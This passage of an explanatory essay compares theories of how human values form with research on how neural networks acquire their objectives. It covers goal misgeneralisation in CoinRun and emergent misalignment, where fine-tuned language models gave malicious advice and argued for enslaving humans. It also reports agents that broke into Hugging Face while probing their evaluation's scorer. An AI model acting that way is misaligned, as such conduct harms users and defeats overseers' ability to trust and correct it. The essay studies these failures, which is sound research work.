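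In these experiments Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward themselves. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, used simulated natural selection instead. Their agents inherited rewards for eating and for moving, with random mutations. Well-fed agents had more offspring, and starving agents tended to die. A liking for food evolved reliably from random beginnings, but the reward for movement varied. Some agents evolved a slight dislike of movement, which saves energy, while others evolved a strong liking for it, which made them restless and inefficient foragers. Selection evidently doesn't determine every detail of a reward, so two successful populations may pass on quite different drives.

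These simulations of tiny worlds show that a useful reward can differ from the goal it serves, but their agents value a corridor only as a route to something else. People seem to value their friends for their own sake, and no simulation of this kind has produced an agent that values anything in that way.

### What genes can point to

Genes can easily set up a drive like thirst, partly because the body has sensors for it. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot set up a similar drive for anything that a person must first form a concept of, such as death. A child is born without a concept of death and learns it from dead birds, stories and funerals. Which neurons come to represent the concept depends on her experience. To connect a fear circuit to it in advance, her genes would have to specify a location in the brain that has not yet been determined.

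Turner compares this to the problem facing engineers who want an AI to value trees. Their network will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but they can't write code beforehand that will find it among the network's millions of connections. Nerve cells from the retina, by contrast, are in predictable places, so genes could build a rough detector for cute faces and connect it to a reward. But Turner argues that no innate circuit detects when someone is thinking about their family, considering an affair or suspecting a swindle.

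He presents the situation as a trilemma, in which at least one of the following must be true:

1. Designers of AI can overcome the problem of locating learned concepts, and evolution did overcome it.
2. Evolution overcame it in a way that designers cannot copy.
3. Genes have no direct access to most of the concepts and thoughts that matter to people.

Turner defends the third. People who are blind from birth care about others too, though their brains develop a very different layout. This counts against the objection that concepts form in roughly the same place in everyone, so genes could target the usual location. Turner put the chance that evolution had found some cleverer method at under 4 per cent, then raised it to 8 after a conversation with a colleague and lowered it to 3 after reading a critique of old theories of instinct. These are personal estimates with no calculation behind them.

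Some evolutionary psychologists object that the argument would also rule out the evolution of hearts. Genes never "scan" a finished heart, yet hearts evolved because variants that worked better spread. This objection misses Turner's point, because selection can favour a circuit that responds to the concept of death only if some mutation can produce one. Each person has to learn that concept, whereas genes build a heart by much the same steps in everybody.

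A better reply is that evolution may not need the location. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, then learns in detail what that thing looks like. The innate part can be crude because it only has to pick out the right target once, at the right age. This method sometimes picks the wrong target, as when geese followed Konrad Lorenz. Critics add that animals regulated hunger, temperature and mating long before they had a large cortex, so evolution could attach new learning to bodily signals that already worked. Turner accepts that this history makes his case less certain.

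Both replies describe indirect routes, so they are compatible with the claim that no gene directly specifies a fear of death. But they weaken the inference that innate drives must therefore be few and simple.

### Values that grow from rewards

Turner and Quintin Pope developed the third option into *shard theory*. In their account, a human value is a shard, meaning a collection of learned habits of thought and action that simple innate rewards have strengthened and that certain situations activate.

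Suppose a toddler drinks some juice and the sugar triggers a reward. Whatever she was thinking and doing just before, such as noticing the carton and reaching for it, becomes more likely to happen again. At first she only learns to grab juice when it is in front of her. As she learns more about the world, the same reward strengthens longer plans, such as walking to the kitchen or asking her grandmother. Her grandmother is also warm, smiles at her and comes when she cries. A shard can form around her grandmother too, and because the girl was thinking about her grandmother when the rewards arrived, she comes to value her grandmother rather than the rewards.

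This would explain how someone can value a thing for its own sake when no innate circuit represents it. It also fits the way people's values compete. A man can sincerely resolve at breakfast to stick to his diet and still want a biscuit when he sees the tin at night, because the two situations activate different habits.

Shard theory is less informative about why people with very different childhoods come to care about many of the same things, such as friends, children and what others think of them. Similar innate rewards and broadly similar experiences might be enough to explain this, but that depends on exactly what the rewards respond to, and calling them "simple" doesn't specify that.

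### Fur coats and kind parents

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, warned against overestimating the role of experience. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) is named after a television story in which a captain finds the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids. He removes it and takes it back to his own ship, which can then pass through them too. Yudkowsky sees the same mistake in proposals to make an AI kind by giving it loving but occasionally strict parents.

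Yudkowsky's main comparison is between a child's response to kindness and an animal's fur. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs genes for the coat, genes for sensing the cold, and genes that connect the two, which is more machinery than it would need to have a thick coat all year. Someone who watches the fur grow as the temperature falls may still conclude that the cold alone caused it, because the genes stay the same while the temperature changes. Likewise, parents see that kindness tends to bring out kindness in a child, but they don't see the inherited machinery that makes her respond. The same upbringing wouldn't work on an animal without that machinery, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the idea of "raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college".

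A child's response to an upbringing need not resemble it, either. Children who grow up among adults speaking a makeshift mixture of languages develop a creole with a full grammar, which the adults' mixture lacked. Unlimited indulgence may produce a spoiled child instead of a generous one. Yudkowsky also cites Soviet schooling's failure to produce selfless workers, though Soviet children had selfish adults to learn from as well as propaganda.

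He is right that experience cannot teach a creature with no means of responding to it. The comparison with fur is less helpful for judging how much genetic machinery kindness requires. The genes must contain instructions for the coat whether or not it depends on the weather, so making it conditional can only add to them. But a child who can learn any of several thousand languages does not inherit instructions for each one. A general ability to learn can take less genetic information than a long list of fixed responses, and children might learn kindness through such an ability, as they learn French.

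Yudkowsky's own estimate of how much genetic information specifies the brain also suggests that most of the brain's detail is learned. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. If a tenth of that is functional, and a tenth of the functional part specifies the brain's wiring, 7.5 megabytes specify an organ with about 100 trillion connections, or one bit for every 1.7 million connections. Both fractions are guesses, but even if the total were ten times as large, most of the detail in an adult brain would have to come from outside the genome. A few megabytes are still enough to specify some elaborate drives.

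Yudkowsky believes that evolution gave people, among other things, an ability to spot cheats. People do badly at an abstract puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule, but much better when the rule is that drinkers must be over 18. Evolutionary psychologists have taken this as a sign of an innate cheat detector, but familiarity could explain it equally well. A language model from late 2022, which had no evolved cheat detector, showed a similar gap in an informal test with ten tries at each version. It failed the abstract puzzle every time but got it right nine times when the cards were about keeping hands off hot stoves, a rule that doesn't involve cheating.

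### A learner with a steering system

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Turner that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch and with Yudkowsky that inherited machinery makes people social. He divides the brain into two systems, which Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes as a learner that starts out much like an untrained neural network and a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" that supplies the learner's goals and rewards. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, two evolutionarily old parts of the brain.

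Byrnes thinks that the cortex learns "from scratch", but that genes determine its large-scale wiring and so influence which kinds of pattern each region tends to learn. Engineers do something similar when they fix the layers of an image-recognition network but start with random connection strengths. He also thinks the innate rewards are far more intricate than "crude" suggests. Describing them might take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

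*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes that four of these innate rewards account for much of human social life.

| What the reward responds to | If the other person is a friend | If the other person is an enemy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How they feel | Sympathy Reward: it is pleasant when they are happy and unpleasant when they suffer | Schadenfreude Reward: the reverse |
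| How they feel about me | Approval Reward: it is pleasant when they like or admire me | Provocation Reward: it is pleasant to annoy them |

Sympathy Reward would give people the concern for others' welfare that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues needed. Approval Reward would give them a reason to comply with norms, including silly ones. Byrnes thinks it also leads people, over time, to take pride in being honest or helpful when no one is there to admire them.

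Turner's argument seems to rule such rewards out, since "my friend is suffering" is a learned concept. The brain could get around this by reusing circuits it already has. Yudkowsky suggests that people predict others partly by imagining themselves in the same position. If a man sees a stranger drop a rock on her foot, he simulates the pain, and a simple circuit that responds to his own pain makes him wince at hers. The genes then don't need access to the concept of another person's suffering. Byrnes adds that people have rough innate detectors for other humans, which respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch.

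Byrnes also thinks that the brain's reward circuits respond to thoughts as well as events. In *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025), he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it does not respond to thoughts, and he argues that the human drives behind morality and self-image are not behaviorist. If an engineer penalises a machine for lying, but the penalty depends only on what others can observe, it can apply only when the machine gets caught. Byrnes points out that "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" are then the same training signal. A person, however, can feel ashamed just by imagining being found out, and Byrnes reports that this usually stops him when he is tempted to lie.

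His theory fills the gap in shard theory by specifying what the rewards respond to. He says he developed this hypothesis largely through armchair reasoning, and he wants detailed maps of the brain's wiring to test it. Neuroscientists agree that the brain learns by reinforcement only in the broad sense that animals repeat what has worked.

### Evidence from twins

Critics of shard theory think that studies of twins refute it. Identical twins share essentially all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary between people, so a simple estimate of *heritability*, the proportion of the variation in a population that is due to genetic differences, is

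$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

where each $r$ is the correlation between twins. If identical twins' political views correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4, heritability would be 40 per cent, which is about what researchers find for political values. In 2015 researchers pooled results on 17,804 traits from more than 14 million pairs of twins and found an average heritability of 49 per cent. Growing up in the same home usually made little difference. Heritability also tends to rise with age. For intelligence it goes from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood, and one study found an increase in helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven. The critics argue that if genes supplied only a few simple rewards and experience did the rest, the influence of genes should fade as experience accumulates.

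Byrnes replies that people differ in their innate rewards, and that those differences take time to show. He imagines Alice, who grew up without hearing of authoritarian politics but whose innate drives would make it attractive to her. As an adult she meets more people, reads more widely, and finds the ideas that suit her. Genetic differences in curiosity or learning speed could also have effects that build up over time. This is a good answer, and it means the twin studies fit almost any theory in which genes affect rewards or learning. The studies do count against a version of shard theory in which everyone has identical drives.

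Heritability is a poor measure of what is innate. Genes build five fingers on nearly every human hand, but most of the variation in the number of fingers comes from accidents, so its heritability is low. A moral principle that everyone inherited would have a heritability of zero, because no one would differ in it. Political opinions are heritable, but that hardly shows that people are born with them.

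Byrnes also reads the same findings as evidence that ordinary differences in parenting have almost no lasting effect on what sort of adults children become. But most twin studies compare homes within a single society, so they can't measure the effect of anything those homes share, such as a language, a legal system or the belief that slavery is wrong.

### Values made of words

Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks culture plays the main role in shaping human values. In his view, these values are mainly linguistic concepts that people acquire as they learn to predict what others say and do, and innate drives constrain them only loosely.

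A child constantly hears people talk about fairness, courage and greed, so she forms clear concepts of them. She hears "fair" in the same contexts as "good" and "right", words she already associates with rewards. Her brain predicts similar rewards for similar concepts, so fairness begins to feel good too. She then develops habits of thinking in terms of fairness, which can persist even if her opinions change.

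On this view, drives matter most when they are urgent. A starving person, for example, looks for food. Once someone has enough to eat and somewhere to sleep, primary rewards become infrequent and give her little guidance, so she asks what a person in her position *should* do and draws the answer from her culture. The cortex can also override innate reactions, as when someone recognises that a frightening snake is only a photograph.

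Millidge's account explains why values can spread through repetition alone. If people who favour low taxes always mention gun rights as well, a listener who likes one will tend to start liking the other, although neither implies the other. The account also fits values that no plausible drive rewards, such as a preference for one version of a national anthem.

Millidge's account is weaker on why anyone cares about "good" and "right". Children presumably come to like those words because they hear them along with smiles, hugs and approval, but that works only if they already like these. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, schoolchildren learned what the residents of Neighborhood X did but didn't adopt their standards, so children don't automatically adopt a value when they hear or see that others hold it. The study used only a slideshow, though, which is far less exposure than an upbringing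 provides. Hunger strikers look like better evidence for Millidge, because they put a political idea above one of the strongest drives. But many of them also want their comrades' admiration, and Byrnes would say that one drive has outweighed another. Millidge calls much of his account speculative.

### Human experience without human drives

If engineers gave a machine everything a child sees and hears but rewarded it only for passing exams, it would probably learn a lot about what people value, because that helps predict what they will say. The theories make different predictions about what the machine would come to want.

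If shard theory is right, an AI trained with rewards would come to value whatever it was attending to when the rewards came. If it were rewarded for passing exams, that might be understanding, the examiner's signature or a stolen answer sheet. Training it on human experience would therefore not be enough to give it human values. But engineers might be able to make it kind without locating its concept of kindness, because people become kind without their genes specifying where that concept is in the brain. Turner therefore thinks AI designers would learn something very important if the third option in his trilemma were true, or if the first were.

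Yudkowsky expects the machine to keep pursuing exam results however lovingly its trainers treat it, just as a machine built to maximise paperclips would keep maximising them. He accepts that its surroundings will affect it, but thinks the effects will depend on its design. He also thinks it would be easier for designers to build a machine that is unconditionally kind than one that becomes kind if its parents are kind.

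Byrnes expects callous indifference from future machines that learn by reinforcement as he thinks brains do, but he considers today's language models much easier to align. His remedy starts from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and leaves out the two rewards that respond to enemies. Sympathy Reward alone could produce a machine that straps everybody to a table and gives them heroin, since that would maximise their pleasure. Approval Reward should restrain the machine by making it care about what people want and take pride in respecting their wishes.

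But Byrnes does not assume that human drives would work the same way without a human body, a human culture and a human pace of growing up. A machine with these drives might extend its sympathy to teddy bears or withhold it from people. The drive for approval might also keep humans honest only because they can usually imagine getting caught, in which case it would stop working on a machine powerful enough never to get caught. He has gone back and forth on whether this is a real problem.

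Millidge is the most hopeful about a machine that learns from human language. It should form concepts of human values simply by predicting what people write, and it would have no hunger or jealousy to compete with them. Its designers would still need to make it act on those concepts and keep it from exploiting flaws in its own concept of what is good. Language models are evidence that prediction can teach such concepts, since they can discuss consent to an injection in more detail than most adults. But knowing about a value does not determine which goal a model's training gives it.

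Psychopaths provide a rough natural experiment. Many grow up in ordinary families and speak fluently about right and wrong, yet show little concern for the people they hurt. Byrnes would predict this for someone with a normal education and very little Sympathy Reward, and it is hard to explain if people acquire their values mainly by learning moral language. The experiment is rough because psychopaths differ from other people in more than sympathy, including in how they respond to fear and punishment, and some had terrible childhoods.

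## How a network's biases select its learned objective

Most engineers train a neural network by *gradient descent* rather than trying to copy human drives. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the score. After many rounds the network scores well, but several different objectives can produce the same high score, so the score alone does not determine which one the network learns.

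A network's inductive bias determines which objective it learns. This bias comes from the network's layout, starting weights, training method and earlier learning, and it makes some solutions easier to reach than others. People easily confuse the bias with the objective. The bias is a tendency of the learning process, while the objective is a product of that process and guides the trained network's behaviour. For example, a network biased towards simple rules may learn to pursue coins, walls or praise without pursuing simplicity itself.

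### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns any points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels differed in every other way, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route. (*CoinRun* (2023), which followed the same set-up, used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of play.)

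Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: in a new setting, an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. It differs from giving the agent a badly chosen reward. The reward for the coin was exactly what the designers wanted, and the agent did badly by that standard. It also differs from incompetence, and they define it in a way that separates the two. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and

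$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the path the agent takes, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of that path averaged over agents that pursue some goal or other, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability averaged over fixed routines that pursue none. They checked the definition on a small grid. A policy that walked to where the goal used to be came out as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999. One that got stuck when it started from a new square scored only 0.07.

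In CoinRun, the agent might have been trying to go right or to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. But the agent's *critic*, the component that estimates how much reward lies ahead, produced its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to the estimates. Training on a single reward had produced one proxy for the coin in the agent's behaviour and a different one in its critic.

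In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either yellow things or lines, so the preference for colour must have come from the agent's bias.

A fairly small amount of evidence could overcome the bias in CoinRun. When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The learning method also matters. *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained by another method learned to go for the coin after practising on the new kind of level, even without information about rewards there.

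However, designers can only include examples that separate two goals if they have thought of both. The bias can also be hard to overcome. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where cheese appeared within a region around the top right-hand corner. The agent kept relying on the cheese's location until that region was quite large.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to its reward. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good policy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying. Deployed systems can similarly focus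 on how people score them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Measuring a bias towards simplicity

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because the proxies give more frequent feedback or because they rely on features that are simple for the network. Testing the second idea requires a measure of simplicity that applies to networks.

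In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) provided one for small networks. They used yes/no rules like those in the example of the child and the nurse, but with seven features instead of three. That gives $2^7 = 128$ kinds of case and $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible rules. They set a ten-layer network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which rule it computed each time. The share of samples in which it computed rule $f$ estimates $P(f)$, the network's prior for that rule before any training.

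To measure a rule's complexity, $K(f)$, they wrote out its 128 verdicts in a row and calculated how far the row could be compressed. A rule that allows everything compresses to almost nothing, while a rule without any pattern hardly compresses at all. They found that, roughly,

$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

so each extra bit of complexity halves a rule's probability. If a rule fits all the training examples $S$, its probability after training is

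$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(S)$ is the combined prior probability of all the rules that fit. Two rules that both fit therefore keep the same relative odds that they had at the start, as the four surviving rules about the injection did. Gradient descent does not work by picking rules at random in these proportions, but Mingard and colleagues cite evidence from many kinds of network that the results are similar to a first approximation.

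A bias of this strength is just enough to keep complex rules from dominating. The number of rules with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$, which cancels the $2^{-K}$ in the prior, so a network with random weights is about as likely to compute a rule of low complexity as one of high complexity. If the bias were slightly weaker, with $P(f) \propto 2^{-0.8K(f)}$, the combined probability of the rules at each level of complexity would be proportional to $2^{0.2K}$. Rules at a level 50 bits higher would together be about a thousand times ($2^{10}$) as likely, so the network would nearly always compute a complex rule.

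Mingard and colleagues weakened a real network's bias toward simple rules by drawing its starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks with the normal and the weaker bias on 64 of the 128 cases until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion rules fit each training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance, however simple the correct rule was. When the correct rule was simple, the network with the weaker bias made significantly more errors than the normal one, even though its prior still made the simplest rules about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average rule. When the correct rule was very complex, both networks did badly.

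Larger networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern. These networks were too big for Mingard and colleagues to calculate directly how likely rules of each complexity were to fit the training examples, so they rely on the resemblance to the small network. They think that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training method adds. All of their networks classified inputs, so the experiments did not measure goals, though it is reasonable to guess that networks also tend to acquire simple ones.

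### What counts as simple

A network's idea of a simple rule can be quite different from a person's. The basic unit of a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Consider what a single unit can do with the child's four surviving rules:

| Rule | Weight for hurt | Weight for broken promise | Weight for no agreement | Wrong if the total reaches |
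| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Harm rule | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counting rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Patchwork rule | No weights work | | | |

The counting rule was the longest of the four when written with "and", "or" and "not", but a single unit can compute it as easily as the consent rule and the harm rule, and its weights are the tidiest. A preference for rules that one unit can compute would eliminate the patchwork rule and leave the other three, which still disagree about the injection. If the network learned the counting rule, which few people would consider a moral principle, it would classify the nurse's injection as wrong because she had run out of numbing cream, although the man had told her to go ahead.

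CoinRun has the same difficulty. Someone watching the game would guess that the goal was to get the coin, because she knows what coins are for. To an untrained network, the coin is a small patch of pixels, while moving right works in every training level. Similarly, avoiding blame could be easier to learn than avoiding harm, because blame is often immediate and obvious, while harm may be delayed or hidden. A simplicity bias helps a network generalise when the world is simple in the network's own terms, but people's intentions may not be simple in those terms. Likewise, the shortest account of someone's behaviour may not identify what she wants.

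### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Language models have more background knowledge than the agent in CoinRun because they have already learned to predict a huge amount of human text. This ought to help them work out what people meant, but it also gives them new biases. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of specialised examples. These were 6,000 requests for computer code, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, and even argued that humans should be enslaved. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and a version of their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

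Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough to cause misalignment.

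The model's training examples, like the CoinRun agent's, fitted more than one lesson. It could have learned to write unsafe code when someone asks for code, or to act like someone who harms the people he is supposed to help. Both lessons produce the answers in the training set, but they lead to different behavior on other subjects.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Good advice on the same subjects did not cause it. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned, so safety training wasn't the cause. They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning, giving it a score for each answer but no examples of bad answers. Rewarding wrong answers still made it broadly misaligned. A score conveys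 far less information than thousands of written examples, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

They looked for that representation with a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, about 2.1 million of them here. Ten features influenced misalignment especially strongly, and one of these corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Some of the reasoning models wrote in their working that they were playing a "bad boy".

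Later researchers reported similar results with open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used subtly harmful advice and asked each model eight questions, 30 times each. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used risky financial advice on a larger model.

| Source | Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
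| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 6% on questions fixed in advance | No such effect after secure code |
| Vetter and colleagues | Four models with 7 to 27 billion weights | Harmful medical, legal or security advice | 17–35% | 0–0.4% after good advice |
| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% | 0.0% without this fine-tuning |

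The percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers used different questions and standards. The controls are more informative. In Vetter and colleagues' experiment, 0.4 per cent is one bad answer in 240.

### Why the broad lesson is easier

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated why models do not simply learn the narrow solution. (This Turner is not the Alex Turner who proposed the trilemma about genes and concepts.) *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and Turner's team found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if it fits the examples well with only a small change to the weights, and stable if it still fits them after the weights are disturbed slightly. This would explain the misalignment in the same way as the run past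 the coin, since both solutions fit the examples and the general one is easier to reach.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the training step size in various patterns, which they hoped would lead some runs to a different solution. No run learned the advice equally well while behaving much better on other subjects. This supports the earlier finding, although the experiment covered only one model and one kind of advice.

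The bias here must include a prior that the model learned earlier, as well as the one that Mingard and colleagues measured in untrained networks. A network with random weights has no concept of a villain, so "act like a villain" is simple only for a model that has read about many villains. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that activated the features behind the misalignment, they found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did. A model may therefore learn the character of a villain from reading without starting to act like one.

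Preventing misalignment by changing a model's initial training text may be difficult. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison of four models, each initially trained on a different selection of text. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including the one that had behaved best beforehand.

### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether emergent misalignment was as widespread as it seemed. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned in both of two runs, and three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect. But all 12 became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical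 advice, which fits Vetter and colleagues' results with small models. Medical advice is also closer to the test questions about harm and safety, so models need to generalize less from it to give misaligned answers.

The order of learning is harder to explain. In the insecure-code runs that led to misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task by the last point before they became significantly misaligned. If the broad lesson is easier, the models should not have learned the narrow one first. Perhaps a small change is enough to make a model write insecure code, and the broad solution becomes the most efficient way to improve only as further training tightens the fit. Zhang and colleagues' finding that misalignment usually rises as training error falls is consistent with this. Another possibility is that the broad change begins early but is too small to detect.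 With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping training before it appeared always meant giving up more than a tenth of what the model was supposed to learn.

Some of the change may also be general degradation from further training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most popular answers caused some too. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data led to broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

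It is also unclear whether these models have acquired an *objective*. The agent in CoinRun went right through the wall every time, whereas Vetter and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers about a quarter of the time. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when asked the same question again, and argues that findings about them may not apply to more realistic models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared 8 models and 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a model's earlier learning affects how a lesson generalizes, but weaker evidence that the model ends up with a stable goal.

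### Pope's comparison with evolution

Some writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, expect trained systems to pursue the wrong goals because something similar happened to humans. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people care about food, love and much else rather than how many descendants they have. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Alex Turner, thinks we can learn very little about AI from this comparison.

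Pope's main reason is that evolution shapes thoughts only indirectly, through genes that affect how people learn and what rewards them. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's thinking, so he compares it to what happens in a person's brain during her lifetime. If we knew exactly how a person learns, which innate rewards she has and what she has experienced, we would learn nothing more about her values from knowing how evolution produced her.

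Pope adds that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness. None of our distant ancestors had the concept, so selection could not favor those who valued it more. As in shard theory, people come to value things that they can easily form a concept of and have found rewarding, so someone who grew up loving dogs will probably not want a future without them. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a member of their family, so they do not simply pursue reward. But Pope thinks their values are related to their past rewards much more straightforwardly than to genetic fitness.

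He originally gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight in predicting how an AI's goals would relate to its training, and evolution about 4 per cent. He later gave much more weight to machine learning results, so CoinRun and emergent misalignment are a fair test of his view.

CoinRun is evidence that direct access to an agent's weights is not enough to give it the intended objective. Gradient descent could change every weight, and the reward was for the coin, but the agent still learned to go right. Being able to adjust the agent's thoughts directly does not help if going right and getting the coin earn the same reward. Pope's partial answer is that the agent learned everything from scratch and may never have formed much of a concept of a coin. The critic's value estimates did not respond to the coin, which suggests the same thing. The agent's habit was also related to its rewarded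 experience in a fairly simple way, and training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere corrected much of it.

Language models are a better test because they already have the relevant concepts. In emergent misalignment, models trained on flawed code came to express contempt for humanity, including support for enslaving people, which the training examples never recommended. This fits Pope's view that learners form values around concepts they can easily represent, since the models took on a familiar kind of character. But the relationship between training and result was less direct than in his examples, such as a person who grows up with dogs and comes to love them.

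Direct access makes mistakes easier to correct, in ways that were not available to evolution. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 200 harmless examples, which removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Engineers can also stop training early when they see the toxic persona become active. But these repairs may hide the problem instead of removing it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that hostile prompts could bring back some of the misalignment in models whose training they had stopped in time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also describes three remedies that reduced the misalignment overall, but it still reappeared in particular contexts, some of them entirely harmless.

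## Giving a machine priors about human values

Engineers can remove much of a model's emergent misalignment after it appears, but they would rather start with a model whose biases already favour what they want it to learn. Researchers have tried to supply such biases by adjusting which acts a model represents as similar, training it on human writing, transferring a prior from a mathematical model, and writing down principles.

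### A sense of which acts are alike

Suppose a robot assistant takes some candy from a shop and its owner tells it off. It should also learn not to take a coin from the till, but whether it does depends on how similar it considers the two acts. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) uses an example like this to introduce *representational alignment*, the degree to which two learners agree about which things are similar.

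Their learners generalise entirely by similarity. In the simplest case, a learner knows the scores of two acts, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and predicts the score of a third:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c\,(y_1+y_2)}{1+d}$$

Scores are positive or negative, with 0 as neutral. The new act has similarity $c$ to each of the old ones, and the old ones have similarity $d$ to each other, where 1 means identical. If the owner gave two petty thefts −40 each, and people would put $c$ at 0.7 and $d$ at 0.6, the prediction for a third theft is −35. A learner that puts $c$ at 0.3 predicts only −15, which is off by 20 points. An equally large error in $d$, putting it at 0.2, gives about −47, which is off by 12. Under simplifying assumptions, Wynn and colleagues derive the same pattern for larger sets of acts, so it matters most that the learner judges correctly how new acts resemble the ones it knows.

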